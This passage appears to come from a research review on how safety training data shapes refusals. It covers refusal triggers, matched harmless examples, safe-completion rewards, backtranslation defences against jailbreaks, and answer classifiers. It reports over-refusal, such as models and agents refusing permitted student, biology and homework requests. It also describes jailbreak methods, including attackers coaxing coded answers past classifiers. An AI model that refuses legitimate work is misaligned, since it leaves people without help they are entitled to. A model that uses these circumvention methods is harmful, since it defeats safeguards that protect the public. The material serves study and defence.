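| Depends on who asks | "Who forged the will?" | Refuse a reader, answer the editor |

Dual-use subjects, where the same knowledge can help or harm, produce all three. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) divides biology questions in a similar way. Fifteen specialists wrote 542 questions. A model should refuse 249 of them for all general users, answer 149 only for verified researchers, and answer 144 for anyone. Many of these 144 are about risky topics but ask only for general or widely known information.

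Even the instructions given to a generator don't reliably show how its questions should be labelled. For *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) reduced unsafe questions to neutral task descriptions, then had GPT-5.4 write a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of each. The ambiguous versions often came out too harmless or too malicious, so the researchers had a second model classify every question, sent the failures back for rewriting and discarded those that failed again.

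They also found that general answers to ambiguous questions were often unsafe, because they could still reveal a useful mechanism or weak point. Answers that turned the request into a safer task and helped with that were unsafe much less often. For the publisher, a vague hint about the niece may give away the ending, while a description of her first scene doesn't. A developer can train the model on answers like that description instead of refusals, as Yuan and colleagues did.

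### When the label depends on who asks

Stating a good reason for a request can make a refusal more likely. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, examined 2,390 legitimate requests that students had sent to chatbots during a cyber defence competition. The models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 30.5% of requests that contained words associated with attacks, such as "exploit", and 11.2% of the rest. They also refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the user's authorisation, for example by saying that the user was on the defending team, and 11.6% of the others.

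The students may have mentioned their authorisation mostly when asking for something sensitive. To test this, Campbell and colleagues removed the mention from refused requests and retried them, which lowered the refusal rate from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that drop could be chance, since a model may answer a repeated request even if nothing in it has changed. The three models also date from 2024. Still, a model can reasonably distrust a claim that anyone can type, and the publisher's assistant should ignore "I'm the editor" and rely on the login.

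A model can learn to answer a question only when the login is present if its training data contains the question twice, once with the login and an answer, and once with no login and a refusal. A general instruction about who may know what is probably not enough. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports that such instructions mainly change how readily a model refuses any request, and do less to help it tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

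User-supplied text raises a related problem. If someone pastes in the last chapter and asks for a French translation, the response will convey the forbidden sentence, but only to a person who already has it. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, summarises rules that let OpenAI's models transform most restricted material a user provides, with sexual content involving minors as an exception. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) takes a stricter view, noting that a professional translator would refuse some texts and that courts have prosecuted people for translating extremist material. Both positions are defensible, and the target output alone doesn't determine which label is right, so the policy has to specify whether to refuse such requests.

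### How harmless phrases become triggers

Labelling mistakes become more serious as the generated questions become more varied. Suppose the publisher's first 100 questions are all close to the secret, and the policy allows only five of them. The next 900 are more varied, and the policy allows 360. If every question is labelled "refuse", the share of wrong labels rises from 5% to 36.5%. The wider dataset covers more of what the assistant must refuse, but it also teaches the assistant to refuse hundreds of questions it should answer.

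Correct labels don't fully prevent this. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied the harmless parts of harmful requests. The request "write a book-club handout that reveals the forger" contains the harmless phrase "write a book-club handout". A model trained to refuse the whole request may learn to refuse requests for book-club handouts.

Xue and colleagues call these phrases refusal triggers. To extract them, they had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training request with only the harmful part removed, then checked that GPT-4o would answer the result and tried again if it wouldn't. They then fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 that rarely refuses anything, giving refusals a weight of 0.2 and answers to harmless questions a weight of 0.8. Fine-tuning raised the model's refusal rate from 3.6% to 71.4% on the harmless rewrites, and from 2.0% to 45.4% on looser rewrites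 that dropped several details of the original. The model therefore refused less often when the questions were less like the training data, though it still refused many of them.

To remedy this, they used the harmless rewrites as training questions, with helpful answers. The next table compares a version of the model trained on 248 of these examples with one trained on about 22,000 general examples from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. Both versions also trained on the same harmful requests and refusals.

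| Test | Before safety training | With 22,000 general examples | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| School maths problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Harmless requests from JailbreakBench refused | 10.0% | 96.0% | 56.0% |
| Harmless requests that look harmful refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests from SORRY-Bench answered | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
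| Harmful requests from JailbreakBench answered | 80.0% | 0% | 3.0% |

The model trained on matched examples did far better on harmless requests but was slightly less safe. The model trained on general examples refused nearly every school maths problem, which is strange after training on 22,000 ordinary instructions with helpful answers. Those examples may have had too little influence on training.

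A second experiment is less open to this doubt. Xue and colleagues used reinforcement learning, and neither version of the model refused any maths problems. The matched examples still lowered the refusal rate for harmless but harmful-looking requests from 98.5% to 57.1%. Safety declined more than in the first experiment, with the share of SORRY-Bench requests the model answered rising from 8.2% to 25.3%.

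The paper says that the method reduces refusals to below their level before safety training, but this happened in only two of its 20 comparisons. Matched examples restored some of the balance, but a model that refuses more than half of the harmless lookalikes still has a serious problem. How closely the examples matched also mattered. When the harmless examples were looser rewrites, refusals of ordinary requests rose from 21.1% to as much as 60.3%.

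Another remedy is to change the refusals instead of the questions. In *Think Before Refusal*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on 1,800 general examples and 200 harmful requests, with a written reason before each refusal. When GPT-4 wrote the reasons, Llama-2-70B went from answering 64% of XSTest's safe prompts to answering 96%, and it still answered none of the harmful ones. Answer-conditioned synthesis could supply such reasons easily, because the target output shows what is wrong with the question. For example, the model could be trained to explain that any good answer would reveal who forged the will, instead of only apologizing.

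### Gaps on both sides of the boundary

In boundary-aware self-distillation, the method of López-Ávila and colleagues, the model writes most of its own training responses. The dataset can therefore lose harmful questions for which the model produces no acceptable refusal and harmless ones for which it produces no acceptable answer. López-Ávila and colleagues warn that the harmless examples can be fewer and less reliable. They had about 40,000 refusals, compared with sets of roughly 5,000 to 12,000 harmless examples.

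Asking again with stronger instructions closed nearly all of the gap in refusals, and a refusal borrowed from another prompt can fill the rest. Borrowing doesn't work for harmless questions, because each needs its own answer. "I can't help with that" is an acceptable response to almost any forbidden question, but a description of the niece answers only questions about her. The harmless questions that the model wrongly refuses are the hardest to get answers for.

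In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), a model with 8 billion parameters had four attempts at each of a set of harmless prompts that resembled attacks, and the developers kept a prompt only if at least one attempt produced an answer. The model refused on 17.5% of attempts. If those refusals were spread randomly across attempts, all four attempts would be refusals for only about one prompt in 1,000. The actual figure was 9%, so the model must have refused certain prompts nearly every time. This procedure discards the prompts that the training data most needs.

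López-Ávila and colleagues built several sets of harmless examples. For one, they generated 12,175 prompts that sound dangerous but aren't, such as questions about shooting in a video game, and kept 11,955 after checking both the prompts and the answers. For another, they wrote a harmless counterpart to each of about 5,000 harmful prompts. A pair might consist of a factual question about a government's refugee policy and a request for propaganda against it.

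The next table shows how adding the counterparts affected two models already trained on refusals and some general harmless data. The test used 1,539 new pairs.

| Model | Harmful half refused | Harmless half refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, without counterparts | 90.6% | 53.0% | 37.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, with counterparts | 87.8% | 4.6% | 83.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, without counterparts | 85.3% | 82.0% | 3.3 |
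| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with counterparts | 81.0% | 28.7% | 52.3 |

Without the counterparts, the DeepSeek model refused harmless questions almost as often as harmful ones. It had mostly learned to refuse questions about politics. A developer who tested it only on harmful questions would have seen a refusal rate of 85% and thought the training had worked.

The difference in the last column is Youden's J, a standard measure of how well a test separates two groups. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) used it to compare 19 models on biology questions that differed only in how dangerous the protein was. Grok 4.20 had the highest J (0.787, where 1 is perfect) but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. However, J is only as reliable as the labels. Some of the "dual-use" questions ask for help designing a molecule that binds to a toxin. A developer might reasonably want the model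 to answer these, because such a molecule could be a step towards an antidote.

The benefit of the counterparts also didn't extend to XSTest's safe prompts. Qwen3-8B refused 13.2% of them with or without the counterparts, and the DeepSeek model's refusal rate rose slightly with the counterparts, from 18.0% to 19.2%. The dangerous-sounding prompts did reduce refusals on XSTest, but the paper gives conflicting accounts of whether they made harmful answers more or less common. Harmless questions evidently come in different kinds too, and covering one kind may do little for another. All of these experiments were on political persuasion, so the results may differ for other subjects.

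### Working back from permitted answers

These results suggest two changes to the method. The developer should judge each generated question against the policy, with the user's context included, regardless of which output it came from. A relevance filter can't replace that judgement, because it only tests whether the question fits the output. The developer should also generate questions from answers that the policy permits on the same subject.

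The publisher would therefore need a second list, of facts the assistant may reveal. It might include "the niece moves back to the village", which happens in the first chapter, and "the solicitor reads the will aloud", which is on the back cover. Questions generated from these sentences will mention the niece, the solicitor and the will, but the assistant should answer them. They would be the kind of closely matched harmless examples that worked best for Xue and colleagues. Instruction backtranslation already generates instructions from harmless text, but that text is usually about an unrelated subject.

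Running both lists also helps to sort the questions. If y is a forbidden output and z is a permitted one, Bayes' rule gives

p(y|x) / p(z|x) = [p(x|y) / p(x|z)] × [p(y) / p(z)]

The question's own probability, p(x), cancels out, and p(y)/p(z) is the same for every question. A developer can therefore compare the two answers using only the reverse model's scores. Suppose "Who forged the will?" has a probability of 0.001 given the forgery and 0.000002 given the niece's return to the village. The ratio is 500, so the question points strongly to the secret. If "What is the niece like?" has probabilities of 0.002 and 0.004, the ratio is 0.5, and the question probably has a good harmless answer.

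The ratio can flag questions for a closer look, but it shouldn't set the label. An open question about the ending may score only slightly above 1 and still need to be refused. The editor's login also doesn't affect the ratio unless the reverse model has learned what the login means.

Nobody seems to have tested this form of the method. Xue and colleagues and López-Ávila and colleagues both made harmless questions by altering harmful ones, which keeps the two sets similar but limits the harmless questions to subjects that the harmful ones already mention. Starting from permitted answers could cover more subjects, though it would still miss some, because the publisher can list a dozen secrets but not everything a reader is allowed to know.

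### Is over-refusal acceptable for the gravest harms?

Some developers may reply that a few wrongly refused questions don't matter if the alternative is helping someone to cause a catastrophe. The reasoning can be put as a rule. Let q be the chance that the person asking would misuse the answer, H the harm if they did, and B the benefit to anyone else. Refusing is better when

q × H > (1 − q) × B

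If one misuse of an answer does a million times as much harm as one legitimate use does good, the developer should refuse even when only about one person in a million would misuse it. For the worst biological risks, this is a strong argument for refusing some questions that almost everyone asks for good reasons.

But the argument assumes that refusing prevents the harm. Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models and found that the most permissive one, DeepSeek-V3.1, answered 379 of the 398 questions that models should refuse for general users. If a refusal prevents only 5% of the harm because people can ask another model, the threshold rises from one person in a million to one in 50,000. A refusal could prevent much more than 5%, since a permissive model may give worse answers, and the test didn't check whether the answers were correct.

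A policy that refuses more requests also needs to catch more of the dangerous ones. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 61 routine tasks adapted from published biology and 46 tasks with a hidden hazard, such as an unnamed protein sequence that turns out to be a toxin. Across 16 set-ups, the agents refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly every set-up refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones.

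The test was hard because the routine tasks were full of alarming words and the hazardous ones avoided them. Most of the refusals came from separate filters that the providers run, so they are weak evidence about refusal training. But they show that caution based on wording can greatly hinder researchers and still miss a hidden danger.

Caution seems to work better when the danger is obvious. In Marshall and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the questions it should have refused, but also 23.7% of those it should have answered, mostly ones close to the boundary. This trade-off can change, however. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of correct refusals rose from 45.5% to 73.5% within weeks, while the share of permitted questions it answered changed by no more than about two percentage points. That improvement, too, appears to have come mainly from a filter.

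Small rates of over-refusal add up when a model works through a long task. Weidener and colleagues note that one refusal can stop an automated research process completely. If a model wrongly refuses 5% of steps, and the steps are independent, it will finish a ten-step task only 60% of the time.

Over-refusal may also spread beyond the dangerous subject. The model López-Ávila and colleagues trained to refuse political manipulation also refused most of XSTest's safe prompts, which cover many other subjects. A developer who deliberately labels borderline virology questions "refuse" could end up with a model that won't help with biology homework.

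Wintermute and colleagues argue that the right level of caution depends on the deployment, and that a public assistant needs a different standard from a service for verified scientists. A developer who decides to refuse borderline questions about the gravest harms should therefore write that into the deployment's policy, so that the labels follow a stated rule. The developer can then generate permitted questions from just outside this wider boundary to keep refusals from spreading past it.

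## Does checking answers make covering the questions unnecessary?

One objection to generating and labelling questions is that the publisher already knows its assistant must not reveal who forged the will, so it could check each answer for that fact before sending it. The same check would cover the answers to a request for a review, a question in Spanish and a question about the solicitor's evidence, so nobody would need to list them.

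Research on how well questions predict answers gives the objection some support. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) had seven open-weight models answer 6,000 prompts, about half of which were labeled malicious in their source datasets. Only 509 prompts got a harmful answer from at least one model, and 18 got one from all seven. A filter that blocked every prompt labeled malicious would have blocked mostly safe answers. The labels and the answers differ partly because many of the labels mark attempts to override a model's instructions, not requests for something harmful.

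Filtering prompts can also miss harm. Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, had people separately rate 1,250 prompts to two OpenAI models and the models' responses. In 40 cases the response was more harmful than the prompt, and in 32 of those the prompt was rated completely safe. A perfect prompt filter would have let all 32 through, though 29 of the responses were only mildly harmful.

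Checking answers can therefore reduce the number of questions a developer has to cover, but each of the main checking methods still depends on questions at some point.

### Guessing the question from the response

One way to check a response is to run the inversion while the assistant is in use. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, proposed this as a defence against jailbreaks:

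1. The assistant answers the user's prompt. If it refuses, the process stops there.
2. A second model reads only the answer and guesses what request led to it, choosing the most harmful one if several would fit.
3. The assistant responds to the guessed request.
4. If it refuses, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise, the user gets the original answer.

A jailbreak disguises the original request, but an attacker has less control over the answer. A request guessed from the answer is usually plain, and models refuse plain requests more reliably.

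Wang and colleagues tested the defence on 50 harmful requests with several attacks. One attack repeatedly rewrites a request based on the model's replies, and they ran it with and without access to the defended system. The next table shows how often each defence succeeded against it.

| Model | Attack had access to the defence | No defence | Model rates its own answer | Backtranslation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
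| GPT-3.5 | No | 36% | 66% | 88% |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | 36% | 46% | 76% |
| Llama 2 13B | No | 64% | 82% | 98% |
| Llama 2 13B | Yes | 64% | 68% | 94% |
| Vicuna 13B | No | 8% | 32% | 94% |
| Vicuna 13B | Yes | 8% | 6% | 56% |

The scoring was generous to the defence. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a failure.

A bad guess can make the assistant refuse a harmless request, so Wang and colleagues added a likelihood check:

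(1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ | x̂, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

where x̂ is the guessed request and the sum covers the first N tokens of the original answer, y. If the result is below −2, the guess doesn't fit the answer well, and the system ignores it and sends the answer. On Vicuna, this raised the quality score for ordinary requests from 6.11 to 6.34 out of 10, compared with 6.80 for no defence, and still stopped 94% of attacks. A stricter cut-off of −1 raised quality to 6.40 but stopped only 90%, because the system ignored more of the good guesses too.

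Wang and colleagues list several ways the defence can fail. The guess may miss the harm, especially if the answer is in a cipher. The defence also relies on the assistant refusing plainly worded harmful requests, so it is of little use for a model without safety training.

Later tests were less favourable. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran seven attacks on two newer models. For Qwen2.5-7B, backtranslation stopped 85.5% of attacks on average, and having the model judge its own answers stopped 80.1%. For Mistral-7B, backtranslation stopped only 75.1%, while self-judgement stopped 93.6%. Mistral has weak safety training and, without a defence, responded safely to only 44% of plainly worded harmful requests. It could often recognise a harmful answer to a question it wouldn't have refused.

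In *Prefix Probing*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) used backtranslation to detect harmful prompts with eight models. Backtranslation's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, ranged from 45.7 to 78.5 out of 100. The same models scored between 82.9 and 86.7 when asked directly whether a prompt was harmful. The comparison is somewhat unfair to backtranslation, because a harmful prompt that gets a safe answer may count as a missed detection even though no harm results.

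### Several guesses instead of one

A single guess at the question behind an answer can easily be wrong, so Yerram and colleagues generate several questions from each answer. Their system first screens the user's prompt with an input filter (here GPT-3.5). If the prompt passes, the assistant answers it, and a reverse model generates questions from the answer. The same filter then screens those questions, and the system blocks the answer if the filter rejects more than a set number of them.

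The next table compares their ordinary and reverse-trained models as question writers. A missed detection is a harmful answer that the system allows, and a false alarm is a safe answer that it blocks.

| Question writer | Threshold | Missed, human-labelled set | Missed, jailbreak set | False alarms, alarming but safe questions | False alarms, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 0% | 36% | 17% | 2% |
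| Ordinary | 4 | 36% | 56% | 12% | 0% |
| Ordinary | 6 | 45% | 71% | 6% | 0% |
| Reverse-trained | 2 | 18% | 53% | 0% | 8% |
| Reverse-trained | 4 | 27% | 65% | 0% | 2% |
| Reverse-trained | 6 | 27% | 69% | 0% | 2% |

The human-labelled set has only 11 questions, so each one changes the rate by nine percentage points. The reverse-trained model's 18% means it missed two questions. The jailbreak set has 72 questions, and the two safe sets have about 50 each.

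Yerram and colleagues chose the questions in both harmful sets because the original filter had missed them, so any detection is an improvement. They also used a GPT-4 judge that read the question and answer together, and it had marked every case in the jailbreak set as unsafe. In the full human-labelled set, it caught all the harmful questions and wrongly flagged 19% of the harmless ones. This isn't a fair comparison of the two methods, because GPT-4 is a stronger model than GPT-3.5 and helped select the test cases. Still, the results suggest that a developer who can afford a strong judge should try asking it directly before generating questions.

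### Rewarding safe answers

Another approach is to train the assistant on the safety of its answers, so that it seldom writes a forbidden one. Yuan and colleagues call their version safe-completion training. The model first learns from examples to answer fully, give only general information, or refuse and suggest an alternative. Reinforcement learning then gives each answer a reward of

r = h × s

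where h is how helpful the answer is and s is how well it complies with the policy, both from 0 to 1.

Suppose a reader asks the publisher's assistant who forged the will. Naming the niece might have h = 1 but s = 0, so the reward is 0. A blunt refusal might have h = 0.2 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.2. Declining to reveal the ending but describing the suspects from the first chapter might have h = 0.6 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.6. The model learns to prefer the third answer.

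Yuan and colleagues compared safe completion with refusal training on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. In an experiment where only the safety training differed, answers from the model trained with safe completion were safer when the user's intent was unclear and about as safe when it was clearly benign or malicious. Its safe answers to malicious prompts were also more helpful, by more than one point on a four-point scale, because it offered alternatives or general information instead of only refusing.

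The larger safety gains were for ambiguous requests about illicit activity and malicious requests about hate. Safety fell slightly for malicious requests about illicit activity, though Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably less severe. GPT-5, which had safe-completion training, was safer than the refusal-trained o3 in every category, by 9 percentage points for ambiguous prompts and 10 for malicious ones. But GPT-5 was also more capable, so the controlled experiment is better evidence for the training method.

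Failures were less serious too. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. In the controlled experiment, human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy rated 90% of the answers from safe completion as safe, compared with 87% from refusal training. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

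This training still depends on which questions the developer includes. It maximises

E[h(x, y) × s(x, y)]

where the average is over prompts x from the training set and answers y that the model writes to them. If the set has no requests for reviews, the model never receives a low reward for revealing the ending in one. It may still generalise from other questions, and learning what makes an answer unsafe might help it do so. Yuan and colleagues report results by intent and subject, which doesn't show how well the training works on kinds of question it left out.

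### Drafting an answer before deciding

A model can also check an answer before the user sees it. In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models to write a short summary of the answer they would give, compare it with the safety policy, and then answer or refuse. The idea is that a jailbreak may hide the purpose of a question, but the purpose usually becomes clear once the model starts to answer.

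For the training data, a model without safety training answered harmful questions, and other models then summarised the answers and explained which policy each one broke. The dataset has 80,426 examples, more than half of them harmless questions. Some of the harmless questions imitate jailbreaks, so that the model being trained doesn't learn to refuse every strange prompt.

The next table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B with random subsets of this data. The safety figures are averages over plain harmful requests and three kinds of attack.

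| Training data | Safe answers | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 7% |
| 262,000 WildJailbreak examples without a draft or check | 74% | 8% |
| 100 examples with a draft and check | 88% | 13% |
| 500 | 89% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 92% | 10% |
| 5,000 | 92% | 5% |
| 80,000 | 94% | 6% |

A few hundred examples produced most of the improvement in safety, which is good evidence for the objection. The model seems to have needed to learn a procedure more than a long list of questions. But the small subsets were random samples from a varied collection, so even 500 examples included several kinds of question and attack.

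Variety also helped in a separate test. Cao and colleagues trained one model on 63,000 examples made only from WildJailbreak prompts and another on the full dataset, which included three further types of attack. The second model better resisted two attacks that neither was trained on. It was also trained on more examples, but the table shows only small gains from extra data, which suggests that variety was the main reason.

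The draft may contain the forbidden answer, so the publisher would have to hide the draft from readers or train the model to write safe ones. Cao and colleagues trained their model by rewarding safe drafts as well as safe final answers. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) reduced over-refusal by instead rewarding a model's reasoning separately from its final answer, so that the model could explore risky interpretations and still finish safely.

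### Answer judges need examples too

Judging an answer can be harder than judging a question. Hu and colleagues had GPT-5 grade prompts and responses that people had labelled. It detected 92% of the harmful prompts but only 48% of the harmful responses. When it marked something as harmful, it was right 82% of the time for prompts and 23% for responses. Harmful responses were rare, which partly explains the 23%, but not why GPT-5 missed about half of them. Many of its errors involved educational answers that mentioned harmful subjects, and adding examples to its instructions didn't solve the problem.

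Training helps if the developer has suitable examples. Mishra and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, on questions paired with their answers. Before further training, it caught 45% of the harmful exchanges, and only 17% of the exchanges it flagged were harmful. After training on about 30,000 labelled exchanges, these figures rose to 88% and 75%. The test prompts were new but came from the same sources as the training prompts, so the results don't show how it would handle unfamiliar kinds of prompts. Feng and colleagues' guard models did far worse on unfamiliar kinds, so an answer judge can have coverage gaps of its own.

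The judge often also needs to see the question, since a bare "yes" can reveal the publisher's secret. Anthropic found a more serious version of this problem in its classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Attackers got the assistant to write answers in coded language that looked harmless without the question.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) addressed this with an exchange classifier, which reads the question together with the answer as the assistant writes it. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the older system, which had separate classifiers for questions and answers. They found two in 226,000 attempts against the exchange classifier, about half the rate. With so few cases, the difference could be luck. If the two systems were equally strong and the attempts independent, testers would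 find two or fewer in the exchange classifier about a fifth of the time. A later system that also read questions and answers together had five in 569,000 attempts, nearly the same rate as the exchange classifier, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

Cunningham and colleagues trained these classifiers on synthetic data, using a written description of what to block, so the judge still needed generated examples to learn from. Answer-conditioned synthesis could supply some of them by pairing one forbidden answer with many questions, including coded ones.

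Filters may also have limits that more data can't overcome. Ball and Gluch (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some language models, no efficient filter can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. They also describe a setting in which filtering outputs is computationally intractable. Their proofs don't show how often these problems arise with real assistants, but they are a reason not to rely entirely on a filter outside the model, whether it checks prompts or outputs.

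### Waiting for the answer

Checking after generation takes time. Wang and colleagues' defence raised Vicuna's average time for an ordinary request from 42 seconds to 87. Stopping the second response after 20 tokens, enough to see whether it was a refusal, cut this to 50 seconds. Cao and colleagues' method took a third longer on maths problems, although a version that skips the draft for ordinary questions almost eliminated the delay. It was also much faster on harmful requests, because a short refusal replaced a long answer.

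Checking answers also takes compute. The first exchange classifier needed about 50% more than the system it replaced. Cunningham and colleagues later cut its compute use by a factor of more than 40, partly by screening all traffic with a small classifier that reads the assistant's internal state, so compute is a weaker argument against checking answers than it used to be. The final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic.

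A judge can also start checking an answer before it is complete. In Mishra and colleagues' tests, classifiers given the first 30% of an answer reached about 85–95% of their score on full answers. Judging early would be risky for the publisher, since a review may reveal the ending only in its last line. If the assistant displays text as it writes, the reader could see the ending before the judge flags it.

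### When the answer doesn't show the intent

Some policies depend on information that isn't in the answer, such as the editor's login, so the judge needs that information too.

OpenAI's policy has a similar feature. Safe-completion training concentrates on answers, but Yuan and colleagues' model should still refuse if a user clearly states an intention to cause harm, even if the policy would otherwise allow the information. The same answer can therefore be allowed in one conversation and forbidden in another. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) deals with this by labelling harmful intent and harmful content separately, and flagging a conversation that has either. Developers who write policies like these need varied examples of how people express intent, which a list of forbidden outputs won't provide.

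### Is inversion more useful as a check?

A developer has good reason to use inversion on each response instead of building a dataset with it. A reverse model tends to produce common questions, which is a weakness when the developer wants rare ones. It helps with a check, though, because the aim is to turn an unusual question back into a familiar one. If a reader asks about the handwriting and the assistant says that it matches the niece's, the reverse model may well produce "Who forged the will?", and the assistant only has to refuse that question.

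Checking answers could greatly reduce the number of questions the publisher has to cover. In the earlier example with 12 secrets, there were 50 kinds of question. If the reverse model always turned a leaked secret into a direct question about it, the publisher would need reliable refusals for only the 12 direct questions. The check also works on answers the assistant has given, so no effort goes into questions it already refuses.

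But the 12 direct questions still have to be in the training data, or the assistant has to refuse them for some other reason. If nobody listed the detective's resignation, the reverse model might correctly guess "Does the detective keep her job?" and the assistant would answer that question again. If a fifty-line review mentions the forgery in one line, the reverse model may guess only "Write a review of the novel", which the assistant would also accept. A judge with the manuscript and the rule about the last chapter would have a better chance of catching both answers.

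The two uses of inversion can also support each other. When a check blocks an answer during testing, the assistant should probably have refused the original prompt. Once the publisher confirms that the policy forbids the prompt, they can add it to the refusal data and generate similar questions from the blocked answer.
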